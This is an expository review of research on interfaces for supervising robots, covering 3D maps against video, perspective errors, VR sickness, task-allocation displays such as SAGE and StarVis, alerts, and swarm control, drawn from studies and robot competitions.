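The evidence for 3D views is strongest for steering a ground robot indoors, through corridors and around obstacles. People did this faster and more safely in both simulated and real buildings when one 3D scene combined the map and the video. Most of these experiments took place on flat floors, with a map that showed only where the walls and obstacles were, so the gain may not carry over to rubble or stairs.

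With a 3D view, operators could also work a movable camera more easily while driving, though this has been shown only with a simulated robot. Results for exploring unfamiliar places are less consistent. In simulation, people finished a map sooner with an integrated 3D display, but in the St. Louis maze, people who had a 3D map instead of video covered no more ground than those with video.

3D views improve search when getting around takes up much of the time, as in the simulated cave and probably the warehouse. When the hard part is recognising something in a picture, the gain is small or absent. There is some evidence that 3D surroundings help people work out where a drone's camera is pointing, and that a 3D scene makes difficult work with two robot arms more reliable, but each finding comes from a single small study.

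Most of the participants were novices, so experienced operators might gain less. In nearly all of these tests, someone was also steering the robot. Participants in the drone test only watched, but they watched a single aircraft and did not have to decide where it should go next. These tests therefore provide little evidence that a 3D view helps a supervisor whose robots navigate on their own and who mainly needs to know which of them has a problem.

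## When does a 3D view mislead, and what does video still do better?

A 3D view can mislead an operator when the model behind it is wrong, for example if a door has closed since the robot measured the doorway. It can also mislead when the model is right, because people misjudge some distances in any perspective picture, including video. But a working video link shows the place as it was a moment ago, with movement and small details that mapping software leaves out.

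### Rescue workers with a map and with video

The remarks that illustrated the five kinds of awareness came from a comparison of two interfaces. Drury and colleagues asked eight people with search and rescue experience to look for victims in a mock disaster site with two robots. The robots had similar hardware and driving modes, but one robot's interface was built around a 3D map and the other's around video.

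The map-centred screen showed walls and obstacles as blue blocks in the middle, with a model of the robot among them and a video panel that turned with the camera. The video-centred screen had a large picture from the front or rear camera, a smaller one from the other camera, coloured warnings of nearby obstacles just below, and a map at the edge.

Each person searched for 25 minutes with each robot while thinking aloud, then had five minutes to drive back to a place they had already seen. The researchers transcribed 100 remarks made with the map-centred screen and 92 with the video-centred one, and classified every remark as positive, negative or neutral for each kind of awareness. The table gives positive and negative remarks as percentages of all remarks made with that screen.

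| Kind of awareness | Map-centred: positive / negative | Video-centred: positive / negative | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 15 / 18 | 14.1 / 14.1 | 0.7 |
| Activities | 6 / 3 | 15.2 / 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Surroundings | 12 / 21 | 29.3 / 23.9 | 0.13 |
| Status | 2 / 6 | 1.1 / 9.8 | 0.28 |
| Overall mission | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3.2 | 0.91 |

The paper's abstract reports that the map-centred screen gave better awareness of location and status, and that the video-centred one gave better awareness of surroundings and activities. But only the difference for activities is statistically significant. People made positive remarks about location almost equally often with both screens, and negative ones more often with the map. For status, there were two positive remarks with the map and one with the video.

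Even the result for activities is somewhat uncertain, because a standard correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01. Still, a plausible explanation is that people watching video could see the surroundings move past, or stay still when the robot got stuck. A small model that has stopped moving on a map is easier to overlook.

The robots also differed in ways unrelated to maps. Only the one with the video-centred screen had lights for dark areas and a rear camera. Some complaints were about one particular 3D design. Its map covered part of the video, and one person said, "Those blue blocks are blocking my view." When the camera turned, the video panel appeared at a slant, and another person kept wanting to tilt their head to look at it.

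Designers can add lights and make the blocks transparent. The slant is harder to fix, because straightening the panel makes the picture easier to read but removes the cue that shows the operator which way the camera is pointing. Drury and colleagues expected the two designs to grow more alike as researchers revised them, and they considered combining map and video an open problem.

### Two places, one pixel

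A screen is flat, so each pixel shows something that lies along a single line from the viewpoint. Suppose a point is x metres to the right of the viewpoint, y metres below it and z metres ahead. Its position on the screen is:

across = f × x/z

down = f × y/z

Here f depends on the zoom. Doubling x, y and z changes neither result, so a point twice as far along the same line lands on the same pixel.

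Suppose a supervisor watches a drone from a virtual viewpoint 20 metres above level ground. A line of sight sloping down at 30 degrees is still 10 metres above the ground at a horizontal distance of 17 metres, and reaches the ground at 35. Every point on that line appears at the same pixel, so a drone shown there could be hovering 10 metres up or standing on the ground twice as far away. If the display shows the drone as a symbol of fixed size, the supervisor can't use its size to tell which.

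Perspective also shrinks depth faster than width. On a floor marked in one-metre squares, a square 10 metres away looks half as wide as one 5 metres away, but only about a quarter as long from front to back. According to *Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005), people tend to assume that depth shrinks only as fast as width. Someone who assumes this will judge the farther square to be only about half a metre long, and the error grows with distance. This misunderstanding appeared in 71% of line drawings by a large group of psychology students.

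People rarely notice the error in daily life because they judge distances accurately within arm's reach, where their own movements keep correcting their estimates. An operator viewing a 3D scene on a screen doesn't get that correction.

An operator can often resolve the ambiguity by moving the viewpoint. From directly overhead, the two possible positions of the drone are 17 metres apart, though this view doesn't show height. A vertical line from the drone to the ground would show both position and height without the operator having to move the viewpoint.

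### Shape or position?

St. John, Oonk and Cowen (2000), in *Using Two-Dimensional and Perspective Views of Terrain*, proposed that 3D pictures are better for understanding shapes and flat views are better for judging where things are relative to each other. An earlier experiment with toy-like blocks had supported both claims. People who saw a 3D picture of a block picked it out from three real ones faster and more accurately than people who saw flat views from the top, front and side. But when a ball hung above the block, people found the cube directly beneath it far faster with the flat views.

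The researchers then tested the idea on terrain. They showed 7-by-9-mile areas as a 3D picture from a 45-degree angle, a shaded 3D picture from straight above, and a map with contour lines in different colours.

| Question | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four ground-level views would you see from the centre? | 18 | Faster with both 3D pictures |
| Could someone at point A see point B? | 27 | Faster with the angled 3D picture than with the map |
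| Which point is higher, A or B? | 27 | More accurate with the map than with either 3D picture |

Accuracy did not differ significantly on the first two questions, and neither did speed on the third. A supervisor might ask something like the second question to find out whether a hill blocks the radio signal between two robots, and something like the third to find out which of two drones has to climb.

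The map's success with the third question is weaker evidence for flat views than it seems, because the map showed each height as a colour and people only had to compare two colours. With the 3D pictures, they had to judge height from shadows and slopes. Adding coloured lines to the 3D scene, or a number beside each drone, might remove the difference.

The experiment with the ball has problems too. In *Combining 2D and 3D Views for Orientation and Relative Position Tasks*, Tory, Möller and colleagues examined a version published in 2001. That experiment's 3D display had no shadows and showed the block from two directions, so people had to rotate one view mentally to match the other. In one version of the task, people with the "flat" display gave their answers on a separate 3D picture, so they had both 2D and 3D views.

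### Using flat and 3D views together

The same research group tested combined displays on 40 students, in groups of eight. In the first task, each student judged the height of a ball above a block in 20 still pictures. Tory, Kirkpatrick and colleagues give the fullest account of the results in *Visualization Task Performance with 2D, 3D, and Combination Displays*.

People were fastest with a single 3D picture in which the ball cast a shadow straight down. They got 36 of 160 answers wrong, but 34 of those were off by only half a block. The shadow apparently showed them which part of the block the ball was above, but not exactly how high it was.

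People made the fewest mistakes with a combined display, which showed a 3D picture beside flat views. They made significantly fewer than with either 3D-only display, but the difference from flat views alone just missed significance (p = 0.056). The mistakes people did make with the combined display tended to be large.

In the second task, people tilted a plane until it cut a ring in half, like slicing a bagel. They were fastest with a 3D picture alone, but significantly less accurate than with flat views or both together. They also underestimated their errors. A similarly overconfident operator might close a robot's gripper before it was in line with a valve.

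When the ring happened to appear edge-on, people were as accurate with the 3D picture as with the other displays. This supports giving operators a movable viewpoint, but finding the best view takes time, and an operator may not know which one it is.

Many people who had both kinds of view got the plane roughly right with the 3D picture, then adjusted it with the flat views. A robot's operator could approach the valve in a 3D scene and check the last few centimetres from the side and from above. The groups were small and the shapes were simple, so the exact rankings may not carry over to robots. However, in another experiment that Tory and colleagues cite, people planned routes over terrain fastest with 3D and flat views side by side.

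### When the model is wrong

Linked views do not help if all of them show the same faulty model. These are some of the ways in which a reconstruction can differ from the place:

| Cause | What the 3D view may show | What may really be there |
|---|---|---|
| Old measurements | An open passage | A door that has since closed |
| A moving person | A figure, or a smear of points, where the person was | Empty floor, with the person somewhere else |
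| Glass | A clear way through | A glass door |
| Drift in the robot's estimated position | The robot in the middle of a doorway | The robot against the frame |
| Missing measurements | Empty space | An obstacle that no sensor has detected |

A person walking at a normal pace of 1.4 m/s can be 14 metres from their position in the 3D model after ten seconds. If the robot does not scan the area again, the outdated figure may stay on the map for the rest of the mission. Software can delete moving objects to keep the map clean, but in a rescue this could remove the people the team is searching for.

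A 3D view built from laser scans can miss glass, because the beam can pass through it, and a mirror can make the view show a room that does not exist. In video, an operator might notice the glass or mirror from a reflection, a handle or a sticker.

Drift matters most in tight places. If a robot's estimated position is wrong by 1% of the distance it has travelled, the error after 60 metres is 60 centimetres. A robot 60 centimetres wide has only 10 centimetres to spare on each side in an 80-centimetre doorway. In the experiment by Drury and colleagues, people sometimes saw the robot go "through" the blue blocks that marked obstacles, so they did not always trust the blocks. That distrust was reasonable, but people who learn to ignore false obstacles may also ignore real ones.

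Missing measurements are easy to overlook in a point cloud. If a laser measures a wall five metres away, the space in front of the wall is probably clear, but the space in any direction where the laser measures nothing is unknown. An occupancy grid can mark the difference, but a point cloud contains only surfaces, so both kinds of space look empty. A gap in the floor could be a stairwell, or a puddle that reflected the light away from the sensor.

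Software can also deliberately remove points from a 3D view. In *A Multi-View 3D Telepresence System for XR Robot Teleoperation*, Dincer, Zaremski and colleagues (2026) reduce their point cloud to about 75,000 points so that a headset can draw it, and delete isolated points as probable errors. Removing isolated points might also erase a thin cable.

Wei and colleagues concluded from their tests of GHOST that such errors can outweigh the benefits of a 3D view. Better reconstruction reduces some errors, but Page and colleagues point out that the extra computation can delay the map.

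#### Marking what is old or uncertain

A designer could fade surfaces that the robot has not measured recently, draw a circle around the robot to show how far off its displayed position might be, and hatch areas that no sensor has covered. Smallman and St. John similarly recommend telling users where they are likely to make mistakes.

A measurement's age alone is a poor guide to whether it is still accurate. An hour-old measurement of a concrete wall is probably still right, while a ten-second-old measurement of a walking person is probably wrong. A display that faded everything older than a minute would make most of an intact building look doubtful but still show the person in full colour. A better display would fade people and doors much sooner than walls.

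It is reasonable to guess that such markings help robot operators, but the experiments with the Brigham Young display and GHOST did not test them. Markings also add clutter, and an operator who sees warnings everywhere may stop noticing them.

### Keeping video for detail

Another remedy is to keep a camera picture next to the part of the model where the operator needs detail. Dincer and colleagues tested this with 31 people who moved one robot arm by hand while an identical arm copied the movement. Wearing a headset, participants put cups inside one another, stacked T-shaped blocks and placed a wire loop around a stand. Each did every task four times with each of four displays:

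- pictures from four cameras
- a point cloud
- the same point cloud with video from a camera on the robot's wrist
- stereo video from a fixed camera above the robot

Participants succeeded most often and were fastest overall with the point cloud and wrist video. They failed most often with the four camera pictures and were significantly slower than with the other displays. They found the point cloud useful for "seeing where everything is", but some described its edges as fuzzy. The wrist video supplied the detail that the point cloud lacked.

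The 3D view and the video differed in more than format. The point cloud lined up with the arm that people were holding, so what they saw matched what they felt, while the stereo video hid the arm. Dincer and colleagues consider this alignment a key reason for the results. The point cloud also came from three carefully aligned cameras around a table, which a robot entering an unfamiliar building would not have.

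The wrist video was on all the time. On a weak link, a robot might instead send a picture only when the operator asks for one. A compressed 640 × 480 still, at 1 bit per pixel, takes about three seconds to send at 100,000 bits per second and is enough to check whether a shape is a coat or a person. But an operator will ask for a picture only if something in the model looks doubtful, so pictures on request work best when the display marks what is uncertain. A single still also can't show whether the robot's wheels are spinning or the person is moving.

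### Why people like realistic displays that do not help

Smallman and St. John use the term "naive realism" to mean "misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays". They trace it to the feeling that seeing is easy, accurate and complete. Designers who feel this way may assume that a lifelike scene needs no explanation.

Their examples come from studies for the US Navy. People preferred small, realistic models of ships and aircraft to conventional military symbols and expected to do better with them, but they identified the symbols better in tests of naming, memory and search. Many aircraft look alike, while designers make symbols easy to tell apart. Perspective can also make an aircraft that is descending towards the east look like one flying level towards the southeast.

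A supervisor with five identical robots would have the same problem, because accurate models of them would all look the same. With a number on each model, the supervisor could tell them apart immediately.

A realistic replay can also be a poor way to show what has changed. Smallman and St. John's group tested two tools for people who had to notice changes on a busy display. One listed important changes in a table, and people using it responded up to 80% faster and missed no changes. The other replayed recent events at high speed. People did worse with the replay than with no tool, because they missed new changes while watching old ones, although many participants and colleagues had expected it to help. A supervisor returning to a robot after ten minutes may therefore find an entry such as "14:05: door closed" more useful than a replay in a lifelike 3D scene.

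Smallman and St. John were summarising their own research on displays that cover much larger areas than a corridor. A later paper, *Naïve Realism: Folk Fallacies in the Design and Use of Visual Displays*, supports the theory with two experiments on understanding terrain.

Under the theory, people can still prefer the better display. In the experiment by Dincer and colleagues, the point cloud with wrist video was both the most popular display and the one with which people did best. Still, the evidence is a good reason not to rely on preference alone, including in studies where operators praise a new 3D view but nobody tests what they know.

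### The cost of choosing a viewpoint

Operators lose time on the task whenever they adjust the viewpoint. With several robots, this lengthens each visit to a robot and lowers fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle. The time needed to regain awareness has the same effect.

Zaman and colleagues found that participants did worse when they aimed a live camera with a joystick than with their heads. The researchers also note that operators may have to choose between moving the robot, turning the camera, switching views and pausing to get their bearings. A navigable 3D view adds to these choices because the viewpoint can be almost anywhere. Buttons for fixed views from behind the robot, from above and from the side would spare operators much of this work.

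A viewpoint that automatically follows the robot saves effort on an ordinary screen, but *A VR System for Immersive Teleoperation and Live Exploration* (2019) warns that it can easily cause motion sickness in a headset. Operators of that system instead walked behind the robot in the virtual scene, or jumped to a new position when the robot was far away. This is probably more comfortable, but operators must then control their own viewpoint as well as the robot.

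### Headset sickness

A common explanation for headset sickness is that the eyes see movement that the inner ear does not sense. If the robot turns and the picture turns with it, the operator sees a turn while sitting still.

Kulisiewicz, Sakcak and colleagues (2025), in *Unwinding Rotations Reduces VR Sickness in Nonsimulated Immersive Telepresence*, tested a remedy for VR sickness using a 360-degree camera. The software measures how far the robot has turned the camera and turns the picture back by the same amount. The operator still sees the camera move from place to place, but the view rotates only when the operator's head does.

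Thirty-six people watched recordings from a camera on a robot arm, with and without this correction, while checking equipment and looking for stickers. They felt less sick and more comfortable with the correction and preferred it, but their performance did not differ significantly. The software's estimate of the camera's direction was off by about 8 degrees on average after two minutes, so a longer mission would need a way to reset the estimate. Participants did not steer the arm, so the experiment does not show whether the correction makes it harder to remember which way a robot is facing.

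A stored 3D scene can also stay still while the model of the robot turns inside it, which may make it more comfortable than headset video. In *Vision in Action* (2025), eight people controlled a robot with a point cloud and with stereo video. They were slightly slower with the point cloud but reported significantly less motion sickness, and six of the eight preferred it. Some of Dincer and colleagues' participants also reported more dizziness with stereo video.

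Sickness is a stronger objection to headsets, especially with delayed video, than to 3D views in general. *The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation* (2025) describes sickness in trials with a real robot as close to a worrying level, and suggests that less delay and sharper video could reduce it substantially. Zaman and colleagues, however, found little sickness with any of their four arrangements.

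Kulisiewicz and colleagues showed each recording for only 4 minutes and 40 seconds, because a pilot study had found this long enough to cause symptoms without making many people quit. A supervisor's shift lasts hours, and an ordinary screen can show the same 3D scene without the risk of these symptoms.

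## How can one person follow what a whole team is doing?

A supervisor can have a good 3D view of each of six robots and still not notice that none of them is searching the east wing. An allocation display is meant to prevent this by showing, across the whole team, which robot or agent has which task and which tasks are unassigned. Of the five kinds of awareness, it mainly supports awareness of activities and of the overall mission.

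### What an allocation display shows

Suppose five robots are searching an office building.

| What the supervisor wants to know | What the display might show |
|---|---|
| Which tasks there are | A marker on each room to be searched |
| Who is doing each one | A line from robot 3 to room 12 |
| How the robot will get there | Its planned route, up the north stairs |
| When it will arrive, and what it will do next | "Room 12 at 14:06, then room 15 at 14:11" |
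| What nobody is doing | Room 9 in red |
| What has failed | Robot 5 crossed out, and its two rooms in red again |

Unassigned work needs its own symbol because it is easy to overlook. If no robot is assigned to room 9, no camera shows the room and no robot will report a problem with it. When a robot fails, its remaining tasks also become unassigned, so the display needs to mark them as well as the broken robot.

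Chen, O'Brien and colleagues describe a working display of this kind in *Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments*. The Australian research agency CSIRO helped build it. Each task is a pin on a 3D map, green if a robot is carrying it out and red if it is unassigned. Blue lines join each robot to its tasks in the order it will do them. In an earlier version, the operator had to look a task up in a table and then find it on the map.

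### Why a good plan can look like a mistake

Suppose two robots have two tasks to do, one each, and these are their travel times:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Robot 2 | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |

Sending robot 1 to B and robot 2 to A takes 3 minutes each, so the total travel time is 6 minutes and both robots are in place after 3 minutes. An obvious alternative is to start with the nearest pair and send robot 1 to A, which takes 2 minutes. Robot 2 then needs 9 minutes to reach B, so the total is 11 minutes and both robots are in place only after 9 minutes.

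In the better plan, robot 1 goes to B instead of its nearest task, A, because robot 2 is so far from B. An operator watching only robot 1 may reasonably think it has made an error and send it to A, which adds five minutes to the total. The operator can see the reason for the assignment only if the display shows the whole plan. Even then, it helps to show the alternative, for example "Swapping these tasks would add 5 minutes".

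Two robots and two tasks allow only two plans. Six robots and six tasks allow 720, and 14 of each allow more than 87 billion. Nobody can compare that many by eye, so software has to do most of the planning.

But the software's plan is best only by the measure it uses. If A is a person calling for help and B is an empty storeroom, it may be right to reach A a minute sooner, even if that makes the total worse. An operator who knows this needs a way to change the plan.

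### Changing a plan that software has made

In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues (2015) tested how well people and software share this work. Forty people worked in pairs, and each pair used six simulated drones to look for 20 hidden targets. One person planned the flights on a map while the other watched the drones' camera feeds on a second screen. The planner assigned every drone by hand in half of the runs, and an algorithm called max-sum proposed the assignments in the other half.

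In max-sum, the drones and a base station exchange messages about the value of each possible assignment, based on travel time, priority and how well each drone suits the task. In simple cases, a drone can work out from the messages how good the best plan for the whole team would be if it took a particular task. If each minute counts as −1, robot 1 in the example above would get −11 for A and −6 for B, so it would choose B. Robot 2 would get the reverse and choose A. In more complicated cases, the algorithm finds a good plan but not always the best one.

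The planner could overrule the algorithm by clicking on a drone and then on another task. The software kept that pairing and planned the other drones around it. The planner could also add or delete tasks, and add points to a route to send a drone over an area worth seeing. Before putting the plan into effect, the planner could check in a side bar when tasks would be finished.

People accepted most of the max-sum algorithm's proposals. They assigned about five drones by hand in each run with max-sum, compared with about 26 without it. In the half of the runs where three drones dropped out unexpectedly, max-sum saved an average of 32 mouse clicks, but the pairs did not find significantly more targets. They completed an average of 5.9 tasks with max-sum and 2.6 without it, but this difference just missed significance (p = 0.052), and the results with max-sum varied widely between pairs.

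After each run, participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX. The planners' average scores were:

| | No drones dropped out | Three drones dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning by hand | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Planning with max-sum | 35.2 | 29.9 |

Ramchurn and colleagues conclude that the algorithm lowers workload when people have to re-plan, but the average reduction was only about one point. When nothing went wrong, the algorithm added about six points. The significant result was that the algorithm's effect on workload depended on whether drones dropped out (p = 0.024).

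Practice may explain part of this, because with each method every pair did the run without drop-outs first. People may have found max-sum demanding in that run because it was new, and easier in the next run because they were used to it.

In interviews, some people said they did not always agree with the new plans. One described watching the next allocation "from the corner of my eye". Others pointed out that the algorithm did not account for their priorities or avoid areas they had already searched. Some worked around its limits by sending two drones to an important area, so that if one dropped out, the algorithm would give its task to the other.

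The displays were otherwise the same for both methods, so the experiment tests who should make the plan. It does not show whether people do better with an allocation display than without one.

### How much of a change's effect should the display show?

An operator who changes one robot's plan may cause problems for the others. *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management* (Cummings and Brzezinski, 2010) tested how many of these effects to show the operator. One person supervised four simulated military drones, each with its own targets and schedule. The operator had to arm and fire each drone's weapons on time, so two drones due at the same time created a conflict. The operator could ask to delay one, but a delay might create another conflict or make the drone late for a later target.

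In an earlier experiment, software highlighted conflicts and recommended delays. People with this help requested more than twice as many delays as people without it, and performed worse. They spent too much time improving the future schedule and too little on the current mission.

The new display, StarVis, showed a grey rectangle for each drone. Triangles extending from its left half marked late arrivals, and those extending from its right half marked conflicts. Triangles for high-priority targets appeared at the top, and taller triangles meant more targets. If the operator ticked a target, yellow triangles showed the problems that delaying it might cause.

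In the "local" version, ticking a target showed the effects on only that drone's schedule. The "quasi-global" version showed the effects on all four schedules, and the operator could tick several targets to see their combined effect. The researchers called it "quasi" global because it covered only the changes an operator chose to examine and did not recommend a way to fix the whole schedule. Operators with the local version could still see the other drones, because everyone had a map and a timeline of all four drones' next 15 minutes.

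Fifteen people took part in three groups. One group used the local version of StarVis, one used the quasi-global version, and one had only the map and timeline. Each person flew two half-hour missions, one with seven unexpected events that required re-planning and one with 13. The group with the local version scored significantly higher than both other groups. The group with the quasi-global version did no better than the group without StarVis.

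Awareness showed a similar pattern, falling sharply in the busier mission for the other two groups but not significantly for people with the local version. However, Cummings and Brzezinski inferred awareness from events such as missed targets and flights into dangerous areas. These events also affected the performance score, so the awareness result is not independent evidence that people with the local version understood more.

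The quasi-global version probably gave people too much to interpret. Ticking one box could change all four shapes, and some people ticked and unticked the same box repeatedly to see what was different. The local version let people put options for different drones side by side. The two versions therefore differed both in how much they showed and in how easily people could compare options, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. Its exact results are also uncertain because each group had about five people.

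Showing more information sometimes helped. In a follow-up experiment, people did better with the local version of StarVis than with a simpler bar chart that showed only late arrivals.

In the two-robot example, considering one robot at a time gave the worse plan because the robots shared tasks, and giving A to robot 1 left robot 2 with a nine-minute journey. By contrast, the local version succeeded with drones that competed mainly for the operator's attention, since most of their targets were already assigned. The case for showing effects across the team is stronger when robots share tasks. A display could show these effects as a single number, such as the five minutes in the example, instead of four changing shapes.

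### Where on the screen should the team's status go?

A display can put each robot's status beside the robot or collect everything in a panel. Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021), in *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, compared these options in a game where pairs of people used nine simulated robots to move six objects. Fourteen people tried four displays:

- no status information
- each robot's heading and current task beside it, and the other person's commands
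- panels at the edges of the screen listing all the robots, faults, objects and recent events
- both kinds of information together

People rated their awareness highest when they had both the panels and the information beside the robots, and next highest with only the information beside the robots. Ratings with the panels alone were only slightly higher than with neither. This fits the proximity compatibility principle, that information people need to combine should be shown close together, because they had to combine a robot's position with its task. But people were rating their own awareness, and the number of points they scored in the game did not differ significantly between displays. Most pairs finished before time ran out, so the game may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

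Panels are still useful because information displayed beside a robot disappears when the robot is out of view. Without a panel, a supervisor who has zoomed in on one corridor would not see a fault on another floor.

When robots work closely together, their positions relative to each other may matter more than the state of each one. In *Experiments with an Ecological Interface for Monitoring Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams*, Kaminka and Elmaliach had 25 people steer the leader of three small walking robots while the other two tried to stay in a triangular formation behind it. One display showed the camera pictures from all three robots. Another showed only the leader's picture, with a shape made from three dots, one for each robot. The shape distorted if a robot fell behind, and that robot's dot grew as it began to lose track of the leader.

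On a course without obstacles, people finished significantly faster with the leader's camera and the team's shape than with three camera pictures, and the robots lost track of the leader less often. This is some of the best evidence for a team display because the robots were real and each person tried all the displays in random order. But the task was narrow, and a team that spreads out to search a building has no correct shape to keep.

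### Displays that teams used in robot competitions

Several teams have used allocation displays in competitions, with real robots at difficult sites. Nobody repeated the same mission with the same robots and a different display, so a good result may be due to the robots, the operator or luck.

#### Two operators and 14 robots

Crossman, Marinier and Olson, in *A Hands-Off, Multi-Robot Display for Communicating Situation Awareness to Operators*, describe SAGE, the display that Team Michigan used when it won a 2010 competition in Adelaide, Australia. The robots had to map a large area and find and disable "dangerous" objects. One operator corrected the map and the other assigned tasks.

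Operators did not have to control SAGE, which zoomed in and out automatically to keep every active robot in view. A line ran from each robot to its goal. Each robot's marker showed its number, direction and status, and stayed the same size however far the view zoomed out. When something important happened, a close-up appeared at the side, but at least half of the screen always showed the whole team.

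SAGE also marked doubtful information in some of the ways designers have proposed for 3D views. It made uncertain walls more transparent, showed unexplored areas as dark, and faded people and other moving objects as the sightings got older.

SAGE was one of four displays, and the others already contained everything the operators needed. Crossman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare the team's performance with and without SAGE because the competition was a one-off. In the third and hardest phase, the operators had to control the robots almost constantly, and no team did well.

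#### One operator underground

In the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, each team had one operator and an hour to find objects such as helmets and backpacks in tunnels and caves. The CSIRO team came second with four ground robots and two drones.

The ground robots shared out tasks by auction. Each robot bid based on a task's cost, its value and the robot's earlier failures, and robots in radio contact used the same rules to work out which one had won. If the network split, two robots could take the same task, and one would drop it when they made contact again. The operator's display could therefore be out of date for robots beyond radio range. A table showed how long ago each robot had last sent a message, which helped the operator judge how far to trust the rest of the display.

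The operator could influence the auction without assigning each task. In the final, the operator suspected that a large unexplored area lay to the right, so they lowered the priority of exploring the left and raised the priority of exploring the right. The robot went right and found a large cave.

One tracked robot spent 66% of its running time doing tasks without human guidance, while the operator directly controlled the other for 72%. The two robots with legs spent about 73% of their time on tasks that the operator had assigned or prioritised. Chen, O'Brien and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the operator had a clear overview, but the figures only measure how the operator used the robots. The researchers also suggest an optional layer that explains why a robot chose a task, so that the operator doesn't have to guess why, for example, robot 1 passed up its nearest task.

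Operators may also be more aware when they are free to step in. Patel and Pinciroli (2019), in *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, had 14 pairs of people build a simple structure with eight real robots. In one arrangement, one person could only choose where objects should go, and the robots did the rest. That person was less engaged than when both people could also control individual robots. They also had only the first half of the job to do, so the limited controls may not fully explain the lower engagement.

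#### A display modelled on strategy games

*Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes the interface that a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used in the same final, usually with four to six robots. Its design draws on strategy games, in which a player manages many units and often has to switch between the whole map and one unit in trouble.

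The screen had three columns. On the left, each robot had a card that summarised its condition, based on more than 30 sensors and status readings. The middle column listed that robot's tasks, and the right column showed a 3D map. An earlier version put every robot's tasks in one list, showing the next four in time order. This worked badly with more robots, especially when the operator had to put tasks off.

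The software also scheduled the roughly 60 tasks needed to start four robots and send them in. In one run of the final event, six robots entered the course in 5 minutes and 31 seconds. At an earlier stage of the competition, before the team had this software, each robot had taken more than five and a half minutes on average. The team also had another year of development and practice, so the software can't account for all of this large improvement.

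In the last run, the operator also went back to an older program to see which areas the robots had classified as risky, because the new interface did not show this. A simplified display can leave out information an operator needs when something unusual happens.

### Do alerts help?

An alert lets a supervisor attend to one robot without checking all the others. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (2024), Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues tested this with novices who watched three or six simulated robots follow set routes on a map. Every five seconds, one robot began to stray. About six seconds later, it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the participant sent it back first. In half the runs, a warning icon appeared in a list beside the map as soon as a robot strayed.

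The researchers analysed results from 21 people. With six robots, people reacted about two seconds sooner when they had warnings, and the median number of robots that stopped per two-and-a-half-minute run fell from two to zero. With three robots, they reacted about one second sooner, and the number of stops did not differ significantly. So the warnings seem to have been more useful when people had more robots to watch.

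The warnings also made people step in when they might not have needed to. With six robots and no warnings, a median of about 18% of the robots' returns to course were self-corrections. With warnings, the median was zero, because people usually acted first. Bahodi and colleagues also report that people were more likely to fixate on alerts. This was harmless in a game with nothing else to do, but a real supervisor might neglect other work to fix a problem that would have resolved itself.

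People scored more points with warnings, but with six robots the gain was only about 170 points out of a possible 9,000. The warnings were always right, whereas real warnings include false alarms, which tend to reduce people's trust in a system.

A team of robots can produce more alerts than anyone can use. In the first phase of the Adelaide competition, SAGE merged 33 duplicate alerts, such as several reports about the same object. It then showed all 48 high-priority alerts but only about half of the others. These counts show that the filter worked as designed, but not that the operators noticed the alerts or that the discarded ones were unimportant. Some alerts also appeared and immediately vanished because the planning software kept assigning a task to a robot and taking it away again.

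The CSIRO team used spoken alerts so the operator could look at pictures of possible finds and still hear which robot had a problem. Messages that a robot could not send while out of contact played when it reconnected. The operator came to use them as a sign that the robot was back, and the researchers recommended adding a dedicated sound for reconnection.

### Live pictures or stored ones?

A supervisor of several robots may miss something important in one camera picture while looking at another. If the robots store their pictures and mark on the map where they took them, the supervisor can look at them later. But a stored picture does not show what is happening now, such as whether a robot is stuck.

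In 2008, Prasanna Velagapudi, Michael Lewis and colleagues compared live video with panoramas stored on the map, in a simulated search with four robots. People searched somewhat better with live video, but the stored pictures seemed to reduce the time pressure of switching between robots. The panoramas may have led to worse search results because they cover only the places where robots took them.

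In 2011, Lewis's research group tested a queue of pictures that software selected from the robots' video. People made fewer errors and had a lower workload with the queue than with live video. Stored pictures may therefore work well if they cover the site thoroughly and the supervisor does not have to search through near-identical ones.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory team used a similar method, in which software picked out pictures that might contain an object and the operator checked them. Each check took about 90 seconds with the team's old interface, and the new one was designed to cut this to 15. An operator checking without interruption could then get through 240 pictures an hour instead of 40. The team could therefore let the software pass on less certain finds, which would reduce the risk of missing objects.

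Watching live video is also dull. In the experiment by Ramchurn and colleagues, the people watching the drones' cameras often called their task boring, and some helped the planner instead of looking for targets.

### When there are too many robots to follow one by one

With a large swarm, a supervisor may not need to know what each robot is doing. In the swarm experiment described earlier, 31 people used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots reach a target and avoid hazards. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, explain that people could not select individual robots because tapping one in a crowd is difficult. Colour showed which robots needed attention. Trapped robots were yellow and lost ones were light blue.

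At least one robot ended within 12 metres of the target in 98% of the 186 tasks, and the robot farthest from the target did so in only 19%. The results also depended on the type of hazard:

| Type of hazard | Median distance from the target to the robots' average position | Median number of robots lost, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 5.8 m | 3.5 |
| Moving | 6.0 m | 7 |
| Spreading | 16.7 m | 4.5 |

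People lost twice as many robots with moving hazards as with scattered ones, although they did about equally well when judged only by distance. The display's design may be partly responsible, because people had to copy each hazard from a text message onto the map and do so again whenever it moved. Showing hazards on the map automatically would have saved that work.

Wattearachchi and colleagues conclude that the interface helped people guide robots to the target and limit losses. The experiment had no comparison, and the robots could find the target on their own, so it is hard to say how much the interface helped. The experiment is more useful for showing where people had trouble.

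### Do these methods work for teams of software agents?

People now also supervise teams of software agents, such as several AI programs working on different parts of the same code. The agents have no physical positions to put on a map, but some of the methods for robot teams do not require position data.

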